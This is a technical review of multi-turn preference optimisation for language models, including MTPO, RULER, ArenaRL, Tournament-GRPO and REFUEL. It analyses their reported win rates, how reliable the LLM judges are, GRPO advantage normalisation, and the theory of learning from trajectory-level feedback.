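
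### The Education Dialogue experiment

Lang and colleagues compared the methods on the tutoring task, which they call Education Dialogue. Gemini Ultra first wrote complete lessons, including both the teacher's and the student's lines. Each prompt named a topic, such as photosynthesis or the Cold War, and gave the student one of four preferred ways of learning and a typical reaction to other methods, such as getting rude or anxious. It also gave the teacher a preferred method and a temperament, such as a tendency to adapt to the student or to blame them.

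The researchers fine-tuned two of Google's T5 language models on these lessons, one to play the teacher and the other the student. The two models then produced new lessons, and Gemini Ultra chose the better one in each pair. The researchers used these choices to train both the reward model for multi-turn RLHF and the preference model for MTPO.

Gemini Ultra's rubric listed clear, enthusiastic teaching, students who feel free to ask questions, active participation, and respectful disagreement. It described these as qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". "Other than" might only mean "besides", but none of the listed criteria is about learning, so an enjoyable lesson that taught nothing could win.

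For comparison, the researchers trained teachers on preferences between single messages, labeled using either Gemini Ultra's predictions of where each message would lead or its judgments of the completed lessons. For each kind of label, they trained one teacher with RLHF and another with Nash-MD, the algorithm from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

For the main results, Gemini Ultra compared 1,000 conversations per pair of methods. "Single-turn RLHF" in the table is the version with guessed labels.

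| Comparison | 770-million-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ preferred to single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ preferred to multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO-τ preferred to the fine-tuned teacher | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF preferred to single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Single-turn RLHF preferred to the fine-tuned teacher | 79.4% | 70.5% |

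Lang and colleagues report 95.1% for this comparison but 6.9% for its reverse, which implies 93.1%. One of the two reported figures is probably a misprint, but the conclusion is the same either way.

Judging whole lessons and using self-play both appear to help, and both help more with the larger teacher. With the smaller teacher, moving from single messages to whole lessons barely improves RLHF, and most of MTPO-τ's lead comes from its differences from multi-turn RLHF. The wins over the fine-tuned teacher are less impressive than they look, because that teacher had learned from many bad lessons, generated with a prompt that gave the teacher only "a small chance" of success.

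A second judge, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL, gave smaller margins. It compared teachers from three training runs of each method and preferred MTPO-τ to single-turn RLHF 64.6% of the time and to multi-turn RLHF 58.8% of the time. It preferred plain MTPO to multi-turn RLHF 56.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across pairs of runs. This weak result suggests some caution about the large Gemini margins, because the Gemini comparisons don't include a measure of how much training runs vary.

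Among the single-turn teachers, Flan-T5 preferred the Nash-MD teacher to the RLHF teacher only 37.2% of the time with guessed labels and 43.2% with labels from completed lessons. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the preference model, which was inaccurate because single messages are hard to judge. They think Nash-MD moved toward the equilibrium defined by this inaccurate model, while RLHF stayed closer to the reference policy.

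The experiment doesn't test whether MTPO won because preferences about lessons contain cycles, since the researchers didn't measure how often Gemini Ultra's choices formed one. In the same paper's Car Dealer task, preferences came from sale prices and so couldn't form cycles on average, yet MTPO still did slightly better than multi-turn RLHF. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. Tuning may also have helped MTPO-τ, since the researchers tried several blending weights for it, an option that multi-turn RLHF didn't have.

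The bigger limitation is that the win rates may not measure better teaching. Gemini Ultra wrote the lessons, labelled the training pairs and judged the finished teachers, so a 95% win rate means that MTPO-τ learned Gemini Ultra's preferences very well. No people compared the lessons, and the student was another small T5 model. Tsai and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as both teacher and judge, cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own output. This bias probably affects the comparison of MTPO with multi-turn RLHF less, because both methods learned from Gemini Ultra's labels.

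### Larger models and later variants

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) came closest to a larger test of the idea in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*. Their methods, MPO and OMPO, also aim for a Nash equilibrium over conversations, but use a preference at every turn and add up the results. OMPO also corrects each update using the previous round's preferences. In theory, this lets it get within ε of the equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for earlier methods, including, by the paper's account, MTPO. In small simulated grid worlds, OMPO got very close to the equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

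They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds and tested it on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn conversations, with GPT-4o mini rating each turn from 1 to 10.

| Method | Preferences used in training | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral model | – | 6.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Whole conversations | 6.36 |
| SPPO, another self-play method | Whole conversations | 6.58 |
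| Step-DPO | Single turns | 6.55 |
| MPO | Single turns | 6.74 |
| OMPO | Single turns | 6.78 |

This appears to be evidence against judging whole conversations. Wu and colleagues also tried estimating MPO's Q-values from the rest of the conversation instead of the current turn alone. This helped a little in the first two rounds, but the win rates were similar by the third.

But the test favours turn-level training, because GPT-4o mini rated each turn separately. The benchmark also fixes the user's messages in advance, so an early question can't change what the user says next. Such effects are the main reason to judge whole conversations. The comparison did not include MTPO.

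Tsai and colleagues worked with single replies, but they show what can happen to the Nash goal in a practical pipeline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a simplified version of Direct Nash Optimization. After three rounds, Llama's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral's from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o was again the judge, and each result comes from a single run.

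The pipeline samples several replies, has a judge score each one, and runs DPO on pairs whose scores differ enough. Preferences derived from scores can't be cyclic, so this step, which was supposed to approximate general preferences, brings back the single ranking that the theory was meant to avoid. The pipeline also adds GPT-4o's own answers to the candidates. In a separate experiment, removing them lowered the win rate against GPT-4o by at least 6 points, so part of the improvement comes from learning from a stronger model.

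Researchers still use reward models too. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language models on preferences between joint trajectories in writing, coding, tool use and travel planning. A version with a learned reward model generally did better than a version of DPO and came close to training on well-defined rewards. In every round, the researchers collected new comparisons from the current team and retrained the reward model on them, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of multi-turn RLHF. However, their preferences came from an underlying reward, so a single score could always fit them, and the experiment can't show how well a reward model handles cyclic preferences.

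Colaço Carr and colleagues address a different limitation, that MTPO needs a finished conversation to judge. For agents that run indefinitely, they define preferences between individual steps (a state and an action) and compare policies by the steps they take on average over the long run. They prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as one that uses the whole history. They also give an algorithm that converges to such a policy and test a neural-network version on 13 problems.

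None of these projects ran MTPO itself on a larger language model or asked people to compare the results. The evidence for MTPO therefore still comes mainly from Gemini Ultra's evaluations of lessons given by teacher models of up to 3 billion parameters.

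## Ranking a group of trajectories

MTPO needs a preference model trained on a judge's labels before self-play can start. A trainer can skip that step by having a prompted judge rank several attempts at the same task during training. GRPO then makes the higher-ranked attempts more likely. The judge can see every attempt in one long call, or compare two at a time in many shorter calls.

### RULER

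OpenPipe's *RULER* uses one long call. OpenPipe, a company that makes software for training agents, released the method in July 2025. The name stands for Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards. It needs no labelled data and no scoring rule for the task, and one round has five steps:

1. The policy makes several attempts at the same task.
2. The program removes the opening that all the attempts share, such as identical instructions, so that the judge reads it only once.
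3. A single prompt shows the judge all the attempts.
4. For each attempt, the judge writes a short explanation and a score from 0 to 1, based on how well the attempt achieved its goal.
5. The program passes the scores to GRPO as rewards.

Including the shared opening only once can shorten the prompt considerably. If eight 5,000-token transcripts share their first 2,000 tokens, the prompt shrinks from 40,000 tokens to 2,000 + 8 × 3,000 = 26,000.

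The judge identifies the agent's task from the system prompt, the instructions that the policy receives before the task begins. OpenPipe therefore advises developers to describe the task clearly there, and to check that description first if every attempt gets a low score. RULER also has a general rubric, which developers can replace with their own, for example to favour answers that cite sources. Using the same task description for the policy and the judge saves work, but anything left out is missing for both.

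OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight attempts to balance variety against computation. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good attempt, but it takes more computation, and a very large one can make the judge less reliable. OpenPipe also suggests larger groups as a remedy for unstable rankings, which is not entirely consistent with this advice. Groups of two have a different problem, because GRPO turns any two unequal scores into advantages of +1 and −1, no matter how far apart the scores are.

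OpenPipe's *Show HN* post announcing the method argues that ranking the attempts together avoids the calibration problems of most judges. If the judge is equally strict with every attempt in a call, the strictness cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean, but if its strictness varies between calls, GRPO treats the variation as a difference in quality.

Some indirect evidence supports judging attempts together. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained a model on joint judgments to find first mistakes, and its F1 scores on four test sets were 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than those of the same base model judging one solution at a time. However, the extra training may explain part of the improvement, and finding a mistake differs from ranking whole attempts. OpenPipe's own tests provide more direct evidence, with RULER slightly outperforming hand-crafted rewards on three of four tasks.

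### When the scores bunch together

OpenPipe's documentation gives a toy example in which a model must tell a joke about computers. The judge gives 0.9 to a joke about why computers never get invited to parties, 0.5 to a weaker joke, and 0.1 to an explanation of why the sky is blue. The table shows how GRPO treats these scores and two other sets.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
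|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.327 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.008 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.356 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 |

The first two rows give the same advantages, although the gaps between scores in the first are forty times as large. A gap of 0.01 could easily come from how the judge happened to word its answer, but GRPO pushes the policy just as hard as it does when one answer is a joke and another is a fact about the sky. The third row has the same ranking as the first, yet the middle attempt now gets a positive advantage. The spacing between scores therefore matters as well as their order, so OpenPipe's claim that only the relative rankings matter to GRPO isn't quite right.

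Scores are more likely to be bunched together late in training, when most attempts are good. Suppose that at first the real quality of the attempts has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Real differences then account for 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 80% of the variance in the scores. If the attempts later become more alike, so that the standard deviation of their real quality falls to 0.02 while the judge's errors stay the same size, real differences account for only 14%. GRPO rescales both sets of scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the later updates are as large as the earlier ones but consist mostly of noise.

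Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call this "discriminative collapse". They had a judge score each attempt in one training group separately, over several rounds. The scores for a single attempt varied about as much between rounds as the scores for different attempts varied within a round. Almost none of the spread in that group can therefore have come from real differences in quality, though this is only one example.

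In the extreme case, the judge gives every attempt the same score, and adding that score to a reward with other parts changes nothing. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained one model to write out reasoning for a problem and had a second, frozen model turn the reasoning into an answer. When they prompted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to score the quality of the reasoning, it gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples.

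At that rate, if the scores are independent, all eight attempts in a group would get the top score 69% of the time. If seven attempts get 1.0 and one gets 0.9, the lower-scoring attempt has a large negative advantage of −2.65. Its advantage would be the same if it had scored 0.99.

On four coding benchmarks, the model that Han and colleagues trained with this judge passed an average of 51.5% of the tasks. Rewarding only code that passed its tests did slightly better, at 52.3%. Replacing the judge with a reward model trained on good and flawed reasoning about the same problems raised the average to 54.9%. So a sensible rubric can be useless for GRPO if the judge applying it can't tell the attempts in a group apart.

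### Five kinds of tournament

ArenaRL ranks attempts through a tournament instead of scoring each one separately. Its judge reads the user's request and two attempts, including their tool calls and final answers, and marks each attempt from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. For travel planning, three criteria concern the search for information and make up 60% of the total, and the other four concern the answer. An attempt with 9 for its search and 6 for its answer gets 7.8 and beats one with 6 for its search and 9 for its answer, which gets 7.2, even though the user would see only the answer. For research reports, the two parts count equally.

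The judge marks each pair of attempts twice, reversing their order the second time, and the program adds up each attempt's marks. The attempt with the higher total wins the match.

Matching every attempt against every other takes 28 matches for eight attempts and 120 for sixteen, at two calls per match. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried four designs that need fewer calls, as well as the full one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on travel planning with each design, using groups of eight attempts. The last column shows how often two judge models preferred the trained model's work to stored attempts by strong commercial models, excluding ties.

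| Design | How it works | Matches for 8 attempts | Judge calls | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | One attempt plays each of the others | 7 | 14 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | In each of three rounds, attempts with the same record play each other | 12 | 24 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | An attempt is out after two defeats, with a random draw | 14 | 28 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor matches set the draw for a knockout | 14 | 28 | 32.5 |
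| All pairs | Every attempt plays every other | 28 | 56 | 32.9 |

Every design improved on the model's win rate before this training, which was 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues chose the seeded knockout, which came within half a point of all pairs with half as many comparisons. The test had 250 travel requests, so each win rate has a standard error of about three points. The result supports the claim that the seeded knockout is about as good as all pairs, but it can't establish that the seeded knockout is better than double elimination.

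The policy writes one attempt by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, and seven more with some randomness. The greedy attempt is the anchor and shows roughly what the policy does by default. The marks from its matches against the other seven give the group a provisional order, which seeds the knockout. The knockout then pairs the first seed with the eighth, the second with the seventh, and so on. Attempts rank by how far they get, and average marks separate those that lose in the same round.

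A random draw can do real damage. With eight attempts, the best two have a one-in-seven chance of meeting in the first round. The second-best attempt then goes out at once and can finish no higher than fifth, even if the judge never makes a mistake. ArenaRL converts ranks to rewards with the formula

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where N is the number of attempts and the best attempt has rank 0. The rewards for eight attempts run from 1 down to 0 in equal steps, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. Finishing fifth instead of second changes an attempt's advantage from +1.09 to −0.22, so training would make the second-best attempt less likely.

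Every group gets these same eight advantages, regardless of the quality of its attempts. If all eight travel plans are almost equally good, one still gets +1.53 and another −1.53, so ranking doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying small differences. Ranking helps only to the extent that the judge is more accurate at picking the better of two similar attempts than at scoring each one. The evidence that judges do better at comparisons gives good reason to expect this, but a tournament between eight indistinguishable attempts would still produce arbitrary ranks.

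A ranking also can't show that the whole group is bad. If every plan relies on a train that doesn't exist, the most attractive plan still gets the largest reward. GRPO would have the same problem with scores, but a trainer could use low scores to discard the group.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, keep the seeded tournament and add extra credit for single steps.

### Travel plans and research reports

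In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared ArenaRL with ordinary GRPO, where the judge scored each attempt separately. For each kind of task, they first fine-tuned the same Qwen model on about 2,600 example trajectories, then trained it on 1,626 travel requests or 2,216 research requests. The travel agent could search for places, plan routes and look up flights and trains, although a language model made up the timetables. The research agent could search the web.

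| Model | Win rate on travel plans (%) | Win rate on completed research reports (%) | Research tasks with a completed report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 |

The 41.8% for travel is higher than the 32.5% in the comparison of tournaments because the main experiment used groups of sixteen instead of eight. With groups of two, ArenaRL reached only 20.8%. Going from eight to sixteen raised the win rate on one-day trips from 34.9% to 58.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger group is more likely to include an excellent attempt for the policy to learn from. ArenaRL can use large groups more easily than RULER because its judge never reads more than two attempts at once. But sixteen attempts take twice as much computation to generate as eight, and the seeded tournament needs 30 matches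 instead of 14.

The win rates understate ArenaRL's advantage on the research tasks because they leave out tasks where the model wrote no report. Research takes many tokens, and models often reached the length limit before writing an answer. GRPO's 25.2% covers only 17 of the 100 test tasks, and those may have been the easier ones. Counting every missing report as a loss would give ArenaRL about 64% and GRPO about 4%, so much of ArenaRL's advantage in practice came from finishing the reports.

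It is less clear that ranking caused the improvement, because ArenaRL's judge read the tool calls as well as the answers, while the judge for GRPO read only the answers. A fairer test would have given both judges the same material.

Three of the criteria for research reports concern the research process, which GRPO's judge wasn't shown. On these, ArenaRL's average win rate was 73%, compared with 30% for GRPO. On the four criteria that concern the answer, it was 58%, compared with 21%. This lead is smaller but still large, so ArenaRL's advantage doesn't come only from testing GRPO on criteria it wasn't trained to meet. But better research also tends to produce better answers, so the extra material shown to ArenaRL's judge could still explain part of the lead.

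GRPO did surprisingly poorly on travel plans, where training left the win rate unchanged. This fits the idea that separate scores had become mostly noise. But separate scores have worked better elsewhere, so this judge or setup could also have been a poor fit for GRPO.

Language models also did the final evaluation. Qwen3-Max judged the tournaments during training, and the final win rates average its judgments with those of Claude 4 Sonnet. One of the two evaluators was therefore the model whose judgments ArenaRL had been trained on, and it used the same criteria. GRPO was trained with the same judge model, which makes the comparison fairer, but the judge assessed only answers during GRPO's training.

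Zhang and colleagues checked the evaluation against human ratings and found 73.9% agreement, which they take as a sign that ArenaRL didn't simply overfit to its judge. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other at a similar rate, 73%, though on a very different task. The check makes complete overfitting unlikely, but it can't confirm the size of ArenaRL's lead over GRPO, because the paper doesn't give separate human win rates for the two systems and the judge could still favour one of them whenever it disagrees with people.

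An example in the paper shows errors that such a judge might miss. A user wants a two-day hiking trip near Chengdu for two people, on a budget of 600 yuan each. The fine-tuned model's plan sends the hikers back to the city overnight and suggests renting a camera for more than the entire per-person budget. After ArenaRL training, the model looks up the main sights one by one, requests a route through them and produces a much more sensible itinerary. It gives the total cost as 460 to 610 yuan per person, but the costs it lists add up to between 560 and 860, so the plan probably exceeds the budget.

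Two further experiments suggest that the method works in more than one setup. On three writing benchmarks, where judges scored each text on its own, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Qwen model without first fine-tuning it on travel examples, and its win rate on searches for nearby places rose from 0 to 71% within 160 training steps. A ranking can thus provide a useful signal even when the first attempts are very poor, as long as some are better than others.

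### Repeating the tournament

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) deals with unlucky draws by repeating the tournament instead of seeding it. Eight attempts enter a knockout with a random draw, and each win earns a point. The program runs the knockout several times with new draws, adds up the points, and rescales them so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Attempts in the correct format get an extra point.

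A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write research reports using web search. The table shows its scores on Deep Research Bench, as judged by the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that supplied the rewards. The row for separate scores averages five methods, some of which need a call for every criterion.

| Source of the reward | Judge calls per task | Training time for first pass (hours) | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
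|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 or more | 11 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

After one pass through the training data, ranking with three knockout tournaments scored six points higher than comparing all pairs and used a quarter fewer judge calls, even though comparing all pairs gives more information about the order. One possible explanation is that repeated knockouts concentrate the reward on the best attempt, which may suit the early stages of training. With a judge that is always right, the second-best of eight attempts wins six of its seven matches when all pairs are compared, which is 86% as many as the best. In a knockout with a random draw, it wins an average of 1.43 matches,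 while the best wins three.

The other explanation is luck. Each row for a tournament or for all pairs comes from a single training run, and the scores vary in a way that is hard to explain except by chance. For example, three tournaments did best after the first pass and worst after the second. Yang and colleagues also tried several other settings, and picking the best of many noisy results makes a method look better than it is.

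The general advantage of tournaments over separate scores looks better supported. A judge that had no part in the training scored the models after the first pass. The tournament-trained models it tested scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and at most 33.5 for separate scores. But on a set of medical questions, the best tournament setting scored 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best separate-scoring method 50.6, so the benefit may be small on other tasks.

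GDPO, which normalises different parts of the reward separately before combining them, also did better than the average for separate scores. It scored 50.7 after the second pass, level with all pairs. Ordinary GRPO with one overall score per report fell from 38.6 after the first pass to 32.1 after the second, back to the model's score before training. With the same kind of score, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, rose from 36.0 to 37.4. We would expect this difference if the division magnified noise as the scores bunched together, but these results also come from single runs.

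Training with tournaments took about five times as long as training with separate scores, even though a tournament among eight attempts needs only seven calls, fewer than scoring each attempt separately. Tournaments are slower because each prompt contains two long reports instead of one, and a round can't start until the previous one has finished. The reward also no longer shows whether training is working. The attempts compete only with one another, so the average reward needn't rise as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues therefore had to track its progress with separate tests.

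They also had the judge read four attempts at a time and pick two winners, which is closer to RULER. A tournament of eight attempts then takes only three calls. A single tournament scored 48.8 after the first pass and 53.1 after the second, more than comparing all pairs did with 28 calls. Repeating the tournament different numbers of times gave scores from 41.2 to 50.0 after the first pass, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the result suggests that a judge can compare several long attempts at once. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a single call that scores the whole group, so it is unclear whether a tournament is worth the extra calls.

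## Turning one verdict into updates for single turns

Suppose a judge prefers one ten-turn lesson to another. In turn four of the winning lesson the teacher snapped at the student, and in turn six of the losing lesson the teacher gave an excellent explanation. The verdict covers all twenty messages, but the policy writes them one at a time. Working out which messages training should make more likely is the credit assignment problem. A tournament rank raises the same problem because it also applies to the whole attempt.

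### Giving every turn the same credit

GRPO in its basic form ignores the problem and gives every turn the advantage of the whole attempt. Training on the winning lesson therefore makes the rude remark more likely, along with everything else the teacher wrote. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the classical formula behind this approach:

update = average of [ (sum over turns of ∇ log π(y_h | x_h)) × (total reward of the trajectory) ]

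The term ∇ log π(y_h | x_h) is the direction to change the policy's weights to make message y_h more likely. The formula multiplies each message's direction by the same total.

This works on average because the same kind of message appears in many trajectories. Suppose that in each of ten turns the teacher either asks a question or lectures, with equal probability, and the lesson's score is the number of questions. Lessons with a question in turn four score 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 on average, and lessons with a lecture there score 4.5. The difference of 1 is the contribution of the question in turn four, because the other nine turns add 4.5 on average in both cases.

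In any one lesson, the other nine turns don't average out, and they move the score up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is more than the effect of turn four. The trainer needs about 36 lessons before the expected difference is two standard errors above zero. With fifty turns per lesson instead of ten, it needs about 196. If the trainer could score turn four by itself, it would need only two lessons, one of each kind.

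Verdicts carry less information than scores. If the judge reports only whether each lesson beats a fresh one by the same teacher, a question in turn four raises the win rate from 41% to 59%, and the trainer needs about 100 lessons to detect the effect. But the trainer can use the same lessons for all ten turns at once.

The problem gets much worse when success depends on every turn. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps to book a trip, and gets each one right half the time. Only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Efroni and colleagues warn that training with the formula above can need exponentially more samples as trajectories get longer, if good behaviour is hard to find by chance. A judge that compares attempts should help, since it can prefer an attempt with seven correct steps to one with three.

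### What theory says about the cost

Efroni and colleagues also studied a less wasteful approach, which estimates what each step was worth. They assume that the total is a sum of hidden rewards, one for each step. Recovering these rewards is like working out the price of bread from receipts that list the items but show only the total. It takes many different receipts, and the standard method is least-squares fitting.

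They measure the cost as regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over K trajectories. With S states, A actions and H steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of their practical algorithm is at most

S² · A^(3/2) · H^(3/2) · √K

When the learner sees a reward after every step, the best possible total shortfall is about H · √(S · A · K). This and the bound for trajectory feedback both grow with √K, so four times as many trajectories halve the average shortfall. The bound for trajectory feedback is larger by a factor of S^(3/2) · A · √H. Some of that gap may come from the algorithm, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm exists.

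*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that a judge's verdict is a sum over turns. The learner gets one label, good or bad, for each trajectory. The probability of a good label is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of features, which can describe the trajectory as a whole. Regret still grows with √K, where K is the number of trajectories, with extra factors for the number of steps and states.

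Neither result applies directly to conversations, because both rely on counting states in a table and a conversation hardly ever reaches exactly the same state twice. More recent work replaces the table with general classes of functions, which could include neural networks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the data cover the behaviour of good policies well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They conclude that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

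*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out that factor for learning from a fixed dataset. If each of H steps can earn up to 1, getting within ε of the best total takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, a factor of H more than with a reward at every step. If ε is a fixed fraction of the largest possible total, the number grows as H², so conversations twice as long need four times as many examples.

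They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Their proof uses a deterministic environment with only two actions, so the extra difficulty comes only from combining H rewards into one number. Preferences between pairs of trajectories give the same dependence on H if they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on the total being a sum. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, learning from a fixed dataset can take on the order of 2^H trajectories for H steps, or over a million for twenty steps. A lesson is closer to this case if a single insult can ruin it.

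Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. They found an algorithm whose sample requirement grows with H³. They also found a two-step problem that is easy with a reward at each step, but where learning from outcomes takes exponentially many samples in the number of features that determine the reward. They show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner can get stuck collecting data that never correct the model's mistakes. Standard RLHF also fits its reward model first, but a language model starts from a much better policy than these worst cases assume.

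Jia and colleagues add a more practical result, that a policy's advantage at each step can serve as the reward the verdict doesn't supply for that step, if the trainer can continue a trajectory from any point. The trainer then needs a way to estimate that advantage.

### Restarting from a shared point

Gao and colleagues estimate it by going back to a turn and finishing the conversation a second time. They call this method REFUEL, short for "regressing the relative future". Restarting is easy with a language model because the state is only text. The program feeds the conversation up to that turn back to the policy, which writes a different message, and the simulated user continues from there. The method needs a simulator because a real student would remember the first version of the conversation.

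To make one training example, the program draws a length of one to five turns and picks one of those turns at random. The policy and the simulated user hold a conversation of that length. The program then returns to the chosen turn, where the policy writes another message in place of its first, and the two continue to the same length. A scorer then gives the two conversations scores r and r′.

Let Q(x, y) be the average final score of conversations that continue from state x with message y. (MTPO's Q-function measures the chance of beating a rival instead.) A single score r may be too high or too low, but on average r equals Q(x, y) and r′ equals Q(x, y′). The difference r − r′ is therefore an unbiased estimate of Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′), which is how much better y was than y′.

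The two conversations are identical before the chosen turn, so only that turn and the ones after it can contribute to the difference between them. In the ten-turn example, restarting at turn nine leaves one later turn that could affect the comparison, while restarting at turn one leaves nine.

REFUEL then needs to turn the difference into an update. Its ideal next policy resembles MTPO's, without the pull towards the reference policy:

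π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp(η · Q(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up every message the policy could possibly write. Taking logarithms gives

ln( π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) = η · Q(x, y) − ln Z(x)

The same equation holds for y′, with the same Z(x), because both messages start from the same state. Subtracting one equation from the other removes Z(x):

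(1/η) · [ ln( π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − ln( π_{t+1}(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) ] = Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′)

The scores provide an estimate of the right-hand side, so training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of

loss = ( (1/η) · [ ln( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − ln( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) ] − (r − r′) )²

Suppose η is 2 and the two conversations score 0.9 and 0.4. Before the update, π equals π_t, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.5² = 0.25. If the update makes the better message 20% more likely and the worse one 20% less likely, the bracket becomes 0.182 + 0.223 = 0.405, and the loss falls to about 0.09. The loss reaches zero when the bracket is 1, where the ratio of the better message's probability to the worse one's is 2.7 times what it was before the update.

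The 0.5 may be partly due to chance. If a second pair of endings gave a difference of −0.1, the best fit to both would be their average, 0.2, and the odds would grow by a factor of only 1.5. Least-squares fitting averages out noise in this way, so one pair of endings per example is enough if there are many examples.

Unlike MTPO, REFUEL doesn't need a critic. Some of its restarts happen at turn one, which also addresses one of Lang and colleagues' objections to comparing single messages, that two messages at turn six can't reveal a bad opening. However, each pair of conversations yields a comparison at only one turn.

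A trained reward model called ArmoRM scores the whole conversation. The loss uses only the difference between two scores, so a prompted judge could presumably replace ArmoRM, but Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

If the fitted policy predicts these differences well, training provably finds a policy about as good as any whose conversations the training data cover. This guarantee does not extend to strategies that the policy never tries.

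### How well REFUEL works

Gao and colleagues trained a model with REFUEL in two rounds, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to simulate the user. They used the same test as for the last-turn methods described earlier, so the table again gives percentage win rates against the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. REBEL is the single-turn algorithm that REFUEL extends.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
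|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| REBEL on the last turn, with the policy's own histories | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL on any turn, with histories from a fixed dataset | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL has the best average of the trained models, at 56.6% compared with 54.2% for the best single-turn method. The much larger Llama model starts far ahead, but REFUEL passes it at turn four and leads 58.6% to 55.4% at turn five.

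These leads are small for a test with 500 conversations. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3.1 points if their errors are independent. At turn five, the lead over the large model is 3.2 points, roughly one standard error, and the lead over REBEL is less than one point. The averages are more precise because they combine five turns, but the 2.4-point lead would be only 1.7 standard errors even if the turns of a conversation were independent, which they aren't.

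The smaller Llama 3.1 model, which had no extra training from Gao and colleagues, averages only about a point below REFUEL. Switching to Meta's next release would have helped nearly as much as REFUEL did, though one could apply REFUEL to the newer model too.

The experiment gives stronger evidence when the user's questions are fixed in advance. On one dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model, and the best version of REBEL won 73.4%, a gap of more than two standard errors. On the other dataset, the figures were 82.8% and 80.2%. The clearest result comes from the setting where an early message can't change what the user says next, which is slightly awkward because planning for the user's response is a large part of the argument for the method.

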